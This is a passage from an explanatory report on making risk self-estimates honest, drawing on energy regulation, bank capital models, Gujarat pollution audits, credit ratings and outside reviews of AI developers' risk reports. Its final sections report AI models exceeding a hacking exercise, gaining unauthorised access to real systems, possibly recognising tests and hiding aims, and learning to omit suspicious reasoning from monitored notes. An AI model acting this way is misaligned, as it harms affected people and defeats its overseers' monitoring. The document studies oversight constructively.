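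British Gas, which pays to use the networks, appealed. It argued that the change could not improve forecasts the companies had already submitted, and would encourage them to expect leniency next time. The Competition and Markets Authority decided that Ofgem was justified in moving the cut-off, but had moved it too far. According to *Electricity distribution*, by the economics consultancy Oxera, the decision reduced what the companies could recover from customers by around £105m. Like the Soviet planners, Ofgem had changed a formula because it disliked the results.

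In 2018 Ofgem considered a harsher version of the menu and two alternatives. One alternative, from the water regulator Ofwat, rewarded low forecasts instead of accurate ones. In Ofwat's example, a company that spends 10% more than the regulator's estimate loses 6 if it forecast that amount honestly, but only 5 if it forecast 10% below the estimate. This could help a regulator that wants companies to aim for lower costs, but a similar rule for AI would reward developers for reporting that their models were safe.

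Ofgem eventually moved towards the other alternative, which depends on how well the regulator can check a forecast. Its *RIIO-ED2 Sector Methodology Decision* (2020) calls this approach the Confidence Dependent Incentive Rate. Companies keep a larger share of their savings on costs that Ofgem can estimate with confidence, and a smaller share where it has to rely more on the companies' own forecasts. Oxera (2021) reports that the shares for local electricity networks would range from 15% to 50%, down from 53% to 58% for most companies. A separate Business Plan Incentive rewards or penalises the quality of the company's plan.

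Ofgem also stopped asking for some forecasts. Under its *RIIO-2 Sector Specific Methodology* (2019), allowances adjust automatically to interest rates and to the prices of construction and labour. A company cannot profit from exaggerating future wages if its allowance follows actual wages.

Companies still ask for more than Ofgem thinks they need. Oxera (2025) reports that Ofgem allowed 85% of the baseline spending companies requested in its latest decisions, up from 74% in the draft decisions and almost the same as the 84% in the previous round. This doesn't prove that the requests were dishonest, since Ofgem's own estimates may be too low. But a company that expects a 15% cut has a reason to ask for more than it needs.

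### Banks that estimate their own losses

Banks resemble AI developers more closely, because regulators ask them to estimate the risk of rare and damaging events. A bank must hold *capital*, money from its shareholders that can absorb losses, and shareholders usually prefer the bank to hold less. Since the 1990s, regulators have let many large banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they need, so a bank that reports less risk can hold less.

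The usual measure of risk for trading losses has been *value at risk*. If a bank reports a one-day value at risk of $10m at the 99% level, it expects to lose more than $10m on only one trading day in 100. Each day with a larger loss is an *exception*. An accurate model should produce about 2.5 exceptions in 250 trading days, which is roughly one year.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes international standards for bank regulators, introduced a back-test based on this count in 1996. Under the original rules, a bank calculated its capital requirement by multiplying its value at risk by at least three, and by more if it had too many exceptions. The committee's revised standard, *Minimum capital requirements for market risk* (2019), keeps the count but applies lower multipliers to a different measure of risk.

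| Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier, 1996 rules | Multiplier, revised standard |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 3.00 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 3.40 | 1.70 |
| 6 | 3.50 | 1.76 |
| 7 | 3.65 | 1.83 |
| 8 | 3.75 | 1.88 |
| 9 | 3.85 | 1.92 |
| 10 or more | 4.00 | 2.00 |

The first four exceptions in a year carry no penalty because even an accurate model will produce some by chance. It has about an 11% chance of producing five or more. But this tolerance also protects banks that slightly understate their risk. Suppose a bank's daily profits follow a bell curve and it reports a value at risk 10% below its honest estimate. It should expect about 4.5 exceptions a year, and will have four or fewer in slightly more than half of years. In those years, it holds 10% less capital and faces no penalty.

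Larger lies are riskier, because a bank that halved its reported figure should expect about 30 exceptions a year. The maximum multiplier alone would not deter it, since four times half the honest figure is still less than three times the whole. The greater threat is that the regulator will stop the bank from using its model. Under the revised standard, this happens automatically to any individual trading desk that has more than 12 exceptions in a year at the 99% level, or more than 30 at the 97.5% level. The desk must then use the regulator's formula instead.

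The back-test also cannot show how bad the worst days will be. A bank could sell insurance against a market crash, earn a small profit almost every day and face ruin on one day in 1,000, yet its 99% value at risk might look excellent. The revised standard therefore calculates capital from *expected shortfall*, the average loss on the worst 2.5% of days. Regulators still use value at risk for the back-test because counting exceptions is easier than checking an average of a few extreme losses.

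### Evidence that banks understated risk

Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk*, tested whether banks understated their risk by counting exceptions, the days when a bank's losses exceeded its own risk estimate. When a bank's equity capital fell, it had substantially more exceptions in the following quarter, as we would expect if banks understate risk when they most need to save capital. The effect was strongest for banks with large trading operations, and when the whole financial system was under stress.

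A market crash could explain part of this pattern, since it can reduce a bank's capital and also make an honestly built model fail. To address this, the researchers used the jumps in Basel penalties at certain numbers of exceptions, which change how much a bank can gain by understating risk. The results were again consistent with a motive to save capital. They concluded that banks' reports are least informative when regulators need them most.

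Banks' risk estimates can be tested against each other, because several banks often lend to the same borrower and each must estimate the chance that the borrower will default. In *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, Plosser and Santos (2018) compared these estimates for large shared loans in the United States. Banks with less capital reported lower risks for the same loans, especially for loans that were large, risky or hard for outsiders to assess. A 2014 version of the paper found differences of up to one percentage point in the average default probability across a bank's loans, enough to raise the bank's main capital ratio by as much as a third.

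Comparing banks' estimates for the same loan can reveal bias before any default occurs. If one bank reports a 1% risk of default and another reports 2%, at least one must be wrong. If banks that are short of capital usually report the lower figure, their interest in a low estimate is a likely reason. The comparison cannot detect a bias that all the banks share.

German data allowed researchers to compare estimates with actual defaults. Germany introduced the model-based rules gradually, so banks had loans under both the new and old rules at the same time. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2016), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, found that actual default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points higher than banks' models predicted. Loans under the new rules defaulted more often than those under the old rules, even though the models estimated that they were safer and banks had to hold less capital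 against them.

The banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which they would have had less reason to do if they had believed the loans were safe. This suggests that their loan officers knew about the extra risk. It is some of the best evidence of shading in any of the fields, because it indicates what the forecasters believed. AI developers may also reveal their beliefs about risk when they set prices, buy insurance or decide which of their own systems a model can use.

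### Limits on banks' models

Regulators on the Basel Committee responded by restricting the models in reforms agreed in 2017. They set minimum values for some of the figures that banks estimate, such as the chance that a borrower will default. They also stopped banks from using their most flexible models for loans to large companies and other banks, because these borrowers default so rarely that there is little data to build the models on.

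The reforms also included an *output floor*. A bank that uses its own models must calculate its total risk as at least 72.5% of what the regulator's standard formula would give. If the formula gives $100bn and the bank's models give $50bn, the bank must use $72.5bn, so it gains nothing by lowering its own figure below that. Banks can still understate their risk down to the floor, but the floor limits how much they can gain. The disadvantage is that a bank whose risks really are low must hold more capital than it needs, which may tempt it to take more risk.

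The committee went further with *operational risk*, which covers losses from fraud, computer failures and other breakdowns inside a bank. Banks had been using their own models to estimate losses so large that they might happen once in 1,000 years. No bank has enough history to test such an estimate, and regulators could not compare results across banks because their methods differed. The committee replaced the models with a standard formula based mainly on a bank's income and, in some countries, its past losses. AI catastrophes are more like these rare losses than ordinary trading losses.

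### AI risks that happen often enough to count

Regulators can test a bank's risk estimates against a new result every trading day, but AI catastrophes would give them almost no results to test developers' estimates against, even if they pooled every developer's record. Suppose each of the twelve developers on METR's list reports a 0.1% annual chance of causing a catastrophe when the true figure is 1%. If the risks are independent, there is still about a 55% chance that five years will pass without a catastrophe.

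Safeguard failures are much easier to back-test. Suppose a developer forecasts that its filters will miss 1% of requests for help with a dangerous task. If outside testers send 1,000 such requests, they should expect about ten to get through. If 20 get through, the forecast was almost certainly too low, because a result that bad would occur less than 1% of the time if the forecast were accurate. The test takes days, and the testers can repeat it whenever the developer changes the model.

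Regulators could also back-test forecasts of how often customers misuse a model, how often an agent takes an action its user did not authorise, and how quickly the developer notices. These events are common enough to count, but the count depends on how hard someone looks and what they include. Anthropic's review of traffic that had bypassed its biological weapons filters flagged 1,197 conversations but found no clearly concerning misuse, so a forecast of "misuse" could be right or badly wrong depending on whether the regulator counted flagged conversations or clearly concerning ones. Banks have less room to argue about a day's trading losses, which are calculated from market prices and audited accounts.

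A regulator could compare developers only if they used the same definitions and faced the same tests. Plosser and Santos's method would be harder to copy, because several banks can hold the same loan, but developers mostly assess their own models. It might work for *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. If two companies sell access to the same model with the same safeguards, their estimates of how often it gives dangerous help should be similar.

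The size of the penalty would also matter. A regulator could copy the Basel multipliers by requiring developers with too many failures to assume a higher failure rate when deciding what safeguards a model needs. The penalty would then grow with the errors, so an honest developer would not lose much after one unlucky result. But if the regulator used each year's results to set a stricter limit for the next, developers would have the same reason as Soviet factories to avoid doing too well.

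For catastrophic risks, the output floor is probably the easiest banking rule to copy, because it does not depend on observed outcomes. A regulator could set minimum safeguards for any model that passed a test of hacking or biological knowledge, whatever the developer thought of the risk. The developer could still report a very low risk estimate, but could not use it to avoid the safeguards.

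## Third-party estimates: who picks, pays and checks the assessor

A regulator that distrusts a company's self-estimate can ask for an outsider's figure instead. A *third-party assessor* is a person or body outside the company that estimates or checks its risks, such as an auditor or a credit rating agency. But the company usually chooses and pays the assessor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that they knew of no audit market that worked any other way.

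### How the stake passes to the assessor

Suppose an auditor makes $10,000 a year in profit from auditing a factory and hopes to keep the client for five years. If the auditor reports that the factory breaks the pollution limit, the factory will hire somebody else and the auditor will lose $50,000. If the auditor falsely reports that the factory complies, there is a 5% chance that the regulator will find out and cancel the auditor's licence, which is worth $500,000. The expected penalty for the false report is therefore $25,000, half of what the auditor would lose by reporting honestly.

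A regulator can change this calculation in two ways. If it picks the auditor itself, the auditor no longer loses a client by reporting honestly. If it checks one report in five, and a check always exposes a lie, the expected penalty rises to $100,000. The factory could still offer a bribe, but it would have to exceed $100,000.

Companies can also get a biased estimate from honest assessors. Suppose the true risk is 1% and five assessors would estimate it at 0.8%, 0.9%, 1%, 1.1% and 1.2%. If a company finds this out before hiring and chooses the assessor with the lowest estimate, it will publish 0.8%. If a regulator picked the assessor at random, the published estimate would be right on average.

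### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, has required outside audits of its more polluting plants since 1996. Each plant hired an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the pollution in its waste water and chimney gases, and reported to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the board could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

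The plants that disclosed what they paid for an audit paid about 24,000 rupees, or roughly $480. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out, so many auditors were presumably reporting readings they had never taken.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the board to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was all 473 plants in two industrial regions that needed an audit from a private firm. They chose 233 plants at random for the new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

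- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges carried out *back-checks*, which are repeat measurements by a second party to test an assessor's report. They returned unannounced to a random 20% of the sites, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.
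- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings were closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the worst quarter 35,000.

The average fee was still 45,000 rupees in the second year, so the bonus cost nothing extra. The formula averaged an auditor's errors across pollutants, counting overstatements as positive and understatements as negative, so an auditor could score well with readings that were imprecise but not biased.

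Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The researchers chose these plants partly to include audit firms that worked under both systems, so this part of the sample was not fully random.

### What the back-checks found

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for suspended particles, the soot and dust from boiler chimneys. The back-checks found that 41% were. Most of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. The back-check readings did not cluster there. They would have if plants had been deliberately keeping their emissions slightly below the limit to save money.

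| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Particle readings at 75% to 100% of the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings at 75% to 100% of the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings for all pollutants that auditors wrongly put within the limit (percentage points above the back-checks) | 28.8 | 5.4 |
| Average gap between auditors' readings and back-checks (standard deviations) | −0.30 | −0.09 |

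The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but auditors still reported suspiciously many particle readings just below the limit.

The result held within individual firms, so better auditors being keener to join the new system cannot explain it. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. When Duflo and colleagues compared reports from the same firm, those produced under the new system were 18 percentage points less likely to show a reading within the limit. The auditors evidently knew how to measure pollution and did so when it was in their interest, which looks much more like shading than sincere bias. An instrument reading also leaves less room for honest self-deception than the company valuations in the E-Settle experiment did.

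About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions in both groups. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new system. The research centre J-PAL puts the reduction at 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Most of the reduction came from cleaner waste water. The difference in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance.

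The size of the reduction depends heavily on a few very dirty plants under the old system. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11 standard deviations but remained statistically significant. They believe the extreme readings were real, because those plants had long records of violations.

The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The plants that cleaned up were the worst polluters, probably because the board mostly punished extreme violations. It threatened closure or cut off the power less than 10% of the time when its own inspectors found pollution up to 1.5 times the limit, but more than 70% of the time when they found pollution above ten times the limit. Accurate reports seem to have changed behaviour only where the board was likely to act on them.

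A second experiment in the same programme supports this. It raised government inspections from about two to about four a year per plant. In preliminary results reported in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), the extra inspections led to more citations, but pollution fell by only about 0.1 standard deviations, which could have been chance.

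Under both systems, between 26% and 36% of plants filed no audit in a given year. Among the plants that did file, the new system's effect on emissions was smaller and not statistically significant. The researchers took this as a sign that the dirtiest plants under the old system were avoiding audits. Buyers in Grossman's apple example would assume the worst about a seller who disclosed nothing, but the board often let plants that filed no audit carry on.

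Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300. The cost estimate left out part of what plants spent on reducing pollution, and the benefit estimate relied on uncertain estimates of the damage from pollution.

### Which part of the package worked

The experiment cannot show how much random assignment, central payment and back-checks each contributed, because every plant under the new system got all three. There were too few plants to test each part separately. The three together clearly had some effect before the bonus began, since auditors under the new system already reported higher pollution in the first year.

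The bonus's effect is easier to isolate because the bonus started later, at the beginning of the second year. Reported pollution under the new system fell during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system when the bonus began. The researchers did not assign the bonus at random, so something else could have changed at the same time, but it is hard to think of another reason for auditors to report more pollution at plants that were getting cleaner.

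There is weaker evidence that back-checks alone improved accuracy. Under the old system, audit firms that had recently had a client back-checked became more accurate at their other plants, perhaps because they realised that someone might check those too.

Higher pay alone probably would not have worked. An honest audit cost about 26,000 rupees more than an invented one, while the new system paid only about 21,000 rupees more than the old one. An auditor who cared only about money and did not fear back-checks would have taken the extra pay and kept inventing readings.

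The parts also depend on each other. Without back-checks, a plant could still bribe an auditor assigned to it. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors known to be lenient would win business. An assigned auditor whose fee did not cover the laboratory bill would have to skimp on testing.

### What India adopted

The researchers recommended that the board use random assignment, fixed fees and back-checks. They left out the accuracy bonus, although it had the best separate evidence of any part.

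The board approved the changes in 2012, but needed the agreement of the Gujarat High Court and introduced them only in 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random across the state, and plants pay a fixed price. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* announced that the new guidelines also required checks on the auditors' work. In 2019, 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* reported that on-site back-checks had still not begun and that officials were checking only the written reports. 3ie, which helped fund the experiment, suggested that a lack of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors, might explain this.

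Gujarat therefore removed much of the auditor's reason to please the plant, but left out the measure most likely to catch an auditor who took a bribe or skipped the work. The researchers never tested this version, so it may not cut false reports by 80%. Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered similar reforms but were still letting plants certify themselves in 2019.

India has since created a national audit system. The Environment Audit Rules (Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change, 2025), issued that August, require auditors to be assigned at random and bar them from having a financial interest in the projects they audit. But the rules list audits "upon assignment by the project proponent" among an auditor's duties, which seems to let companies choose auditors for some purposes. They leave fees to later guidelines. If an auditor and a government official disagree,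 the official's report is final, but this helps only when an official has visited the same site.

*The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, a legal commentary from Law and Other Things, warns that unclear authority and weak transparency could undermine the auditors' credibility. But the environment minister has presented the audits as a way to enforce environmental standards, and *Third-Party Audits Mandated to Curb Illegal Mining* (2026) describes them as part of the government's effort against illegal mines.

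### Bond ratings before and after issuers paid

A credit rating grades how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Investors once paid the rating agencies, but Moody's switched to charging the companies that issue the bonds in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in 1974. For the four years in between, the two agencies rated the same bonds while issuers paid Moody's and investors paid S&P.

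*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. When only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose by about 20% of a rating category on average, as if one bond in five had moved up a full category, and the gap disappeared. Because Moody's had rated the same bonds, a general improvement in the bonds cannot explain this.

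The increase lowered a bond's interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points and saved the average issuer about $51,000 a year. Jiang and colleagues found it only where S&P had more reason to please the issuer, as measured by higher expected fees or lower credit quality.

A higher rating may reflect better information rather than less honesty. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) studied the same changes and found that, after issuers began to pay, the agencies became relatively better at predicting defaults and predicted them sooner. Companies whose bonds received more optimistic ratings from issuer-paid agencies also later earned higher profits. The study attributes these results to companies sharing more private information with agencies they hire. An agency that knows less may give lower ratings out of caution.

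The two accounts are hard to separate. Private information probably matters most for weaker companies, and their bonds were among those whose ratings rose. It does not explain the role of higher fees as easily, unless agencies also learn more from clients that pay more. Both effects may be real, in which case the switch made ratings more informative and more generous. Banning issuers from paying could then make ratings less accurate as well as less biased.

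Later evidence points towards a conflict of interest. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia, who compared an issuer-paid agency with an investor-paid one. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake. They also cite Griffin and Tang, who studied one agency's ratings of complex bundles of debt. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the team that dealt with new business, and the gap between their judgments predicted later downgrades. The agency apparently had better figures than the ones investors saw, which came from the new-business team.

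Agencies usually reply that their business depends too heavily on investors' trust to risk it for any single fee, as *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness* summarises. Reputation does have some value. Even in Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues found signs that more accurate auditors could charge higher prices under the old system, but that wasn't enough to keep most audits honest.

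Charging investors for ratings doesn't remove the conflict of interest either, because investors also want particular ratings. A fund that owns a bond gains if the bond's rating rises, while a fund that has bet against it gains if the rating falls. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes research in which participants biased their ratings according to the client's position. The bias was weaker when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who might notice it. Changing who pays may only change the direction of the bias, unless somebody can check the rating.

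### Home appraisals after the 2009 code

Before an American bank lends money for a house, an appraiser usually estimates what the house is worth. In the housing boom of the 2000s, the appraiser was often chosen by loan officers and mortgage brokers, who earned their commission only if the loan went through. Suppose a buyer has agreed to pay $300,000 and the bank will lend 80% of the price or the appraisal, whichever is lower. An appraisal of $285,000 cuts the loan from $240,000 to $228,000. If the buyer cannot find another $12,000, the sale may collapse, and the loan officer may call a different appraiser next time.

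From May 2009, the Home Valuation Code of Conduct barred loan staff and brokers from choosing appraisers for mortgages that lenders sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-backed companies that buy many American home loans. Ding and Nakamura (2016), in *The Impact of the Home Valuation Code of Conduct on Appraisal and Mortgage Outcomes*, studied approved and rejected applications. They concluded that the code made inflated appraisals less likely but also led to significantly more appraisals below the agreed price, making mortgages harder to get in the aftermath of the financial crisis.

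Some of those low appraisals may have been correct, since house prices had been falling and buyers can overpay, but others may have been mistakes. Many lenders let management companies choose the appraiser, and appraisers complained that these companies favoured cheap, fast work over knowledge of the area. To tell which appraisals were correct, someone would have needed to value a sample of the same homes again without knowing the first result, as the engineering colleges did with pollution.

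The code also left a large source of bias in place, because the appraiser normally knows the agreed price. Calem, Lambie-Hanson and Nakamura (2015), in *Information Losses in Home Purchase Appraisals*, found that about 30% of appraisals exactly matched that price and fewer than 10% were below it. Appraisers who did not know the price should have come in below it far more often. Matches were also more common where a slightly lower appraisal would have made the borrower pay more for mortgage insurance. Statistical valuations, which do not depend on anyone's goodwill, appeared more useful than the appraisals for judging default risk.

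### Telling readers about the conflict

A much cheaper remedy is to let the conflict continue and tell readers about it, so that they can discount the advice.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Students guessed the value of jars of coins they saw only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who had examined the jars closely suggested a figure to them. Some advisers earned more when the students guessed accurately, and others when the students guessed high. In one version of the experiment, the students learned that their adviser gained from high guesses. The figures below are rounded averages.

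| What the adviser's pay rewarded | Advice | Student's guess |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate guesses | $16 | $14 |
| High guesses, not disclosed | $20 | $17 |
| High guesses, disclosed | $24 | $18 |

Disclosure made the students more sceptical. They guessed about $6 below the advice when they knew of the conflict and $3 below it when they did not. But disclosure also led the advisers to raise their figures by $4, which more than cancelled the extra discount. Disclosure therefore benefited the advisers and left the students no better protected.

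Advisers who expect people to discount their advice have a reason to exaggerate, as in the cheap-talk models. They may also feel freer to exaggerate once they have warned people about their bias. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) found support for both explanations in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*. They also found that people discounted biased advice more adequately when they saw it alongside unbiased advice, which suggests that a second estimate is more useful than a warning about the first.

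Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013), in *The Burden of Disclosure*, found that people trusted an adviser less after hearing about a conflict of interest, yet felt more pressure to follow the advice, partly because refusing would look like an accusation. The pressure was weaker if someone else disclosed the conflict or if people could decide in private. This pressure matters more for a patient facing a doctor than for an analyst reading a published report.

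Disclosure's effect on advisers can reverse if they can avoid the conflict. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers choose whether to accept an arrangement that rewarded biased advice. Advisers who would have to disclose it were more likely to turn it down, and their advice was less biased as a result. Disclosure may therefore be better at deterring people from accepting a conflict than at reducing bias from one they can't avoid. In a market where every client pays its own auditor, an auditor can avoid the conflict only by turning down the work.

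These were mostly small laboratory tests with modest payments and little chance to build a reputation. They don't show that disclosure always backfires, but they do mean a regulator can't assume readers will correct properly for what is disclosed.

### What the successful cases share

Gujarat's new auditors had little to gain by pleasing the plant and a good chance of getting caught if they did. The American appraisal code addressed only the incentive to please, and inflated appraisals were partly replaced by low ones that nobody could easily classify as right or wrong. In the ratings market, having a different interested party pay changed whom the agency wanted to please. Having someone with no stake repeat part of the work is probably the feature most worth copying, though officials in Gujarat found it the easiest to postpone.

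An assessor's independence may matter less when the outcome quickly becomes public. Norway's home valuations were accurate even though sellers hired the appraisers, perhaps because everyone could see within weeks how far each valuation was from the sale price. The valuations may have influenced the bids, but they showed no sign of the one-sided errors found in Gujarat's old audits.

A back-check works only if two people can measure the same thing in the same way. The colleges could return to the same chimney with the same equipment about ten days later. Evaluators of AI models do not yet have an agreed way to measure whether a model would evade human control, but they could still repeat each other's tests of narrower abilities, such as how often a model breaks into a practice network.

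Random assignment also has a drawback when an assessor needs months to understand a client. Duflo and colleagues therefore suggest assigning financial auditors for longer than a year. Longer assignments give auditor and client more time to become friendly, which makes outside checks more important. The researchers also warn that the colleges that checked the auditors' work might have begun to collude with them if the experiment had lasted longer than two years.

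An accurate report achieves little if nobody acts on it. Plants just above Gujarat's pollution limit faced little risk of punishment from the state pollution board, and honest audits did not noticeably change how much they polluted the air and water.

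## Independent assessors of AI companies

AI developers mostly choose their own outside assessors and decide what those assessors may see, as Gujarat's factories did with their auditors before the experiment. The main difference is in how the assessors are paid. METR, probably the best-known evaluator, takes no fees from the companies it reviews, but it still needs their permission to see internal information.

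### Who tests the models

Government institutes, nonprofits and commercial contractors all test *frontier models*, the most capable AI models. The British government runs and funds the AI Security Institute (AISI), so the institute has no client to lose by publishing bad news. But no British law compels developers to give AISI models before release, or versions without the usual safeguards, so it relies on them to do so voluntarily.

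AISI has published findings that were awkward for a developer and for itself. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI set Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access on and the safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. AISI reported this publicly in August 2026 and no longer allows internet access by default in its hacking tests.

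METR is funded by donations. Beth Barnes of METR wrote that, to protect its independence, it had not accepted payment from frontier developers for running evaluations. METR also refuses donations from those developers' employees. Donors committed about $71m in the six months to August 2026, according to METR's *Updates*. Developers do give METR free access to models and free credits for running them.

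METR is funded by donations, so no developer can punish it by withholding a fee. The central fund protected Gujarat's auditors in roughly the same way. A developer could still withdraw access, which would hurt an evaluator much as losing a client hurts an auditor. Donors might also be more impressed by alarming findings than by dull ones, since people who pay for research on dangerous AI probably worry about it already.

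A developer that hires a commercial contractor normally picks the firm, pays it and controls what it may publish. Irregular, which tested OpenAI's Astra, is one such contractor, and Anthropic uses the consultancy Accenture. Contractors also build tests that developers run themselves. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that one evaluation partner built all the exercises in which Claude models broke into real systems. Claude's instructions said it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet.

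### Where METR agreed with Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports come closest to a second opinion on a developer's own risk estimate. The first review covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) estimated a very low, but not fully negligible, risk that these models' misaligned actions would contribute substantially to a catastrophe. METR agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). An earlier draft of the review had listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. After Anthropic revised its report and answered questions, three significant and nine minor issues remained.

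One of METR's questions led Anthropic to correct a mistake. Developers watch for misbehaviour partly by reading the reasoning that a model writes down before it acts. If training penalises suspicious reasoning, the model may learn to stop writing it down without behaving any better. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure on the models to do this. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and rewrote parts of the report without changing its overall rating.

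METR also tried to check Anthropic's written answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. This resembles a back-check, but METR had completed only one interview by the time it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) accepted the same rating for a newer model, Opus 4.6, with more reservations. METR thought the model might recognise when it was being tested, which would make good behaviour in tests less reassuring. It was also unsure about one of Anthropic's four main claims, that the model very probably could not hide bad aims from those tests. Anthropic's revisions led METR to drop two significant and six minor issues, none of which concerned the rating.

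### A survey of 16 employees

METR's sharpest criticism, in its May 2026 review, was of how Anthropic assessed the risk from AI that automates research. Anthropic's tests could no longer measure this risk well because its models had become too good at them, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The survey asked whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to the software around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The most sceptical answer was "unlikely", which meant a chance below 50%, so the survey could not distinguish someone who put the chance at 45% from someone who put it at 0.1%.

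Three employees said this was likely, and two said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted all five and then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. But METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no.

Following up on only the alarming answers can bias a survey even if nobody pressures anyone. Suppose two employees misread the question and answered too high, while two others misread it and answered too low. If the company contacts only the first pair, it will correct their mistakes and leave the second pair's mistakes in place. METR also pointed out that the survey's title and introduction told employees which decision their answers would affect.

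METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on the lack of credible reports that anyone had used it to automate a field of research, even after months of public use. With only Anthropic's evidence, METR would probably have disagreed. Its agreement is more valuable because its estimate was partly separate from Anthropic's. METR expected Anthropic to correct its account of the survey, but did not ask for a different rating.

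### A disputed threshold

By August, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "low", but with less confidence than before, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk had been low but added that the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

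Developers often tie extra precautions to a model crossing a threshold, so they may gain more by reporting a model as just below one than by softening a verbal rating. Gujarat's auditors had a similar reason to report readings just under the pollution limit. A single disputed threshold doesn't show that Anthropic did the same, and METR said only that a crossing was plausible.

The review appeared on 5 November, 12 weeks after Anthropic's report and nearly four months after 15 July, the date the report described. Anthropic had released newer models in the meantime. A review this late cannot help anyone decide whether to release the models it covers, though it can improve the next report.

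METR accepted the headline rating in all four of these reviews. Anthropic may have been rating its models honestly, or METR may have been lenient. The number and detail of METR's objections make simple leniency less likely, but there are no outcomes to check the ratings against.

### What the reviews did not catch

An outside review covers only what the reviewer reads. METR had not reviewed the February report's sections on chemical and biological weapons, so it had no chance to catch the gap in the filters that later led Anthropic to correct its rating.

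METR's March review also relied on Opus 4.6 having been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Neither METR nor Anthropic knew then that an early version of the model had gained unauthorised access to a real system in January, during one of the misconfigured tests. METR's statement about public use was still accurate, but the model's record was worse than either organisation believed.

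Anthropic discovered the January incident in August, while it was collecting test records to share with METR. Its earlier search had missed those records. It then widened the search to about 481 million records, used Claude to examine the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found no other incidents as serious. Preparing for outside review had exposed a problem before METR saw anything, much as Gujarat's audit firms became more careful at other plants after a back-check.

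### What Anthropic could block

METR saw very different amounts of evidence from one review to the next. In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's risk report when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have stopped them from publishing anything.

| METR review | Main unpublished evidence | What Anthropic could block | What it removed |
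|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Unredacted report, written answers, one interview | Confidential information | Nothing |
| March 2026 | Unredacted report, answers to more than two dozen questions | Any of the review | One detail about training |
| May 2026 | Survey questions and internal monitoring results | Any of the review | Nothing |
| October 2026 | Internal version of the report | Any of the review | Nothing |
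| November 2026 | Private version of the report and extensive internal data | Non-public information | Most of the key evidence in a companion assessment |

A veto can affect a review even if the developer never uses it, because the reviewer may avoid saying anything that would provoke it. METR had wanted to limit Anthropic's control to confidential information, and the terms have moved in that direction. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's and would publish its results. Akinai (2026), in a Japanese news report, reported that the team had six people, with company computers and desks, and that Anthropic had no veto over the team's risk analysis.

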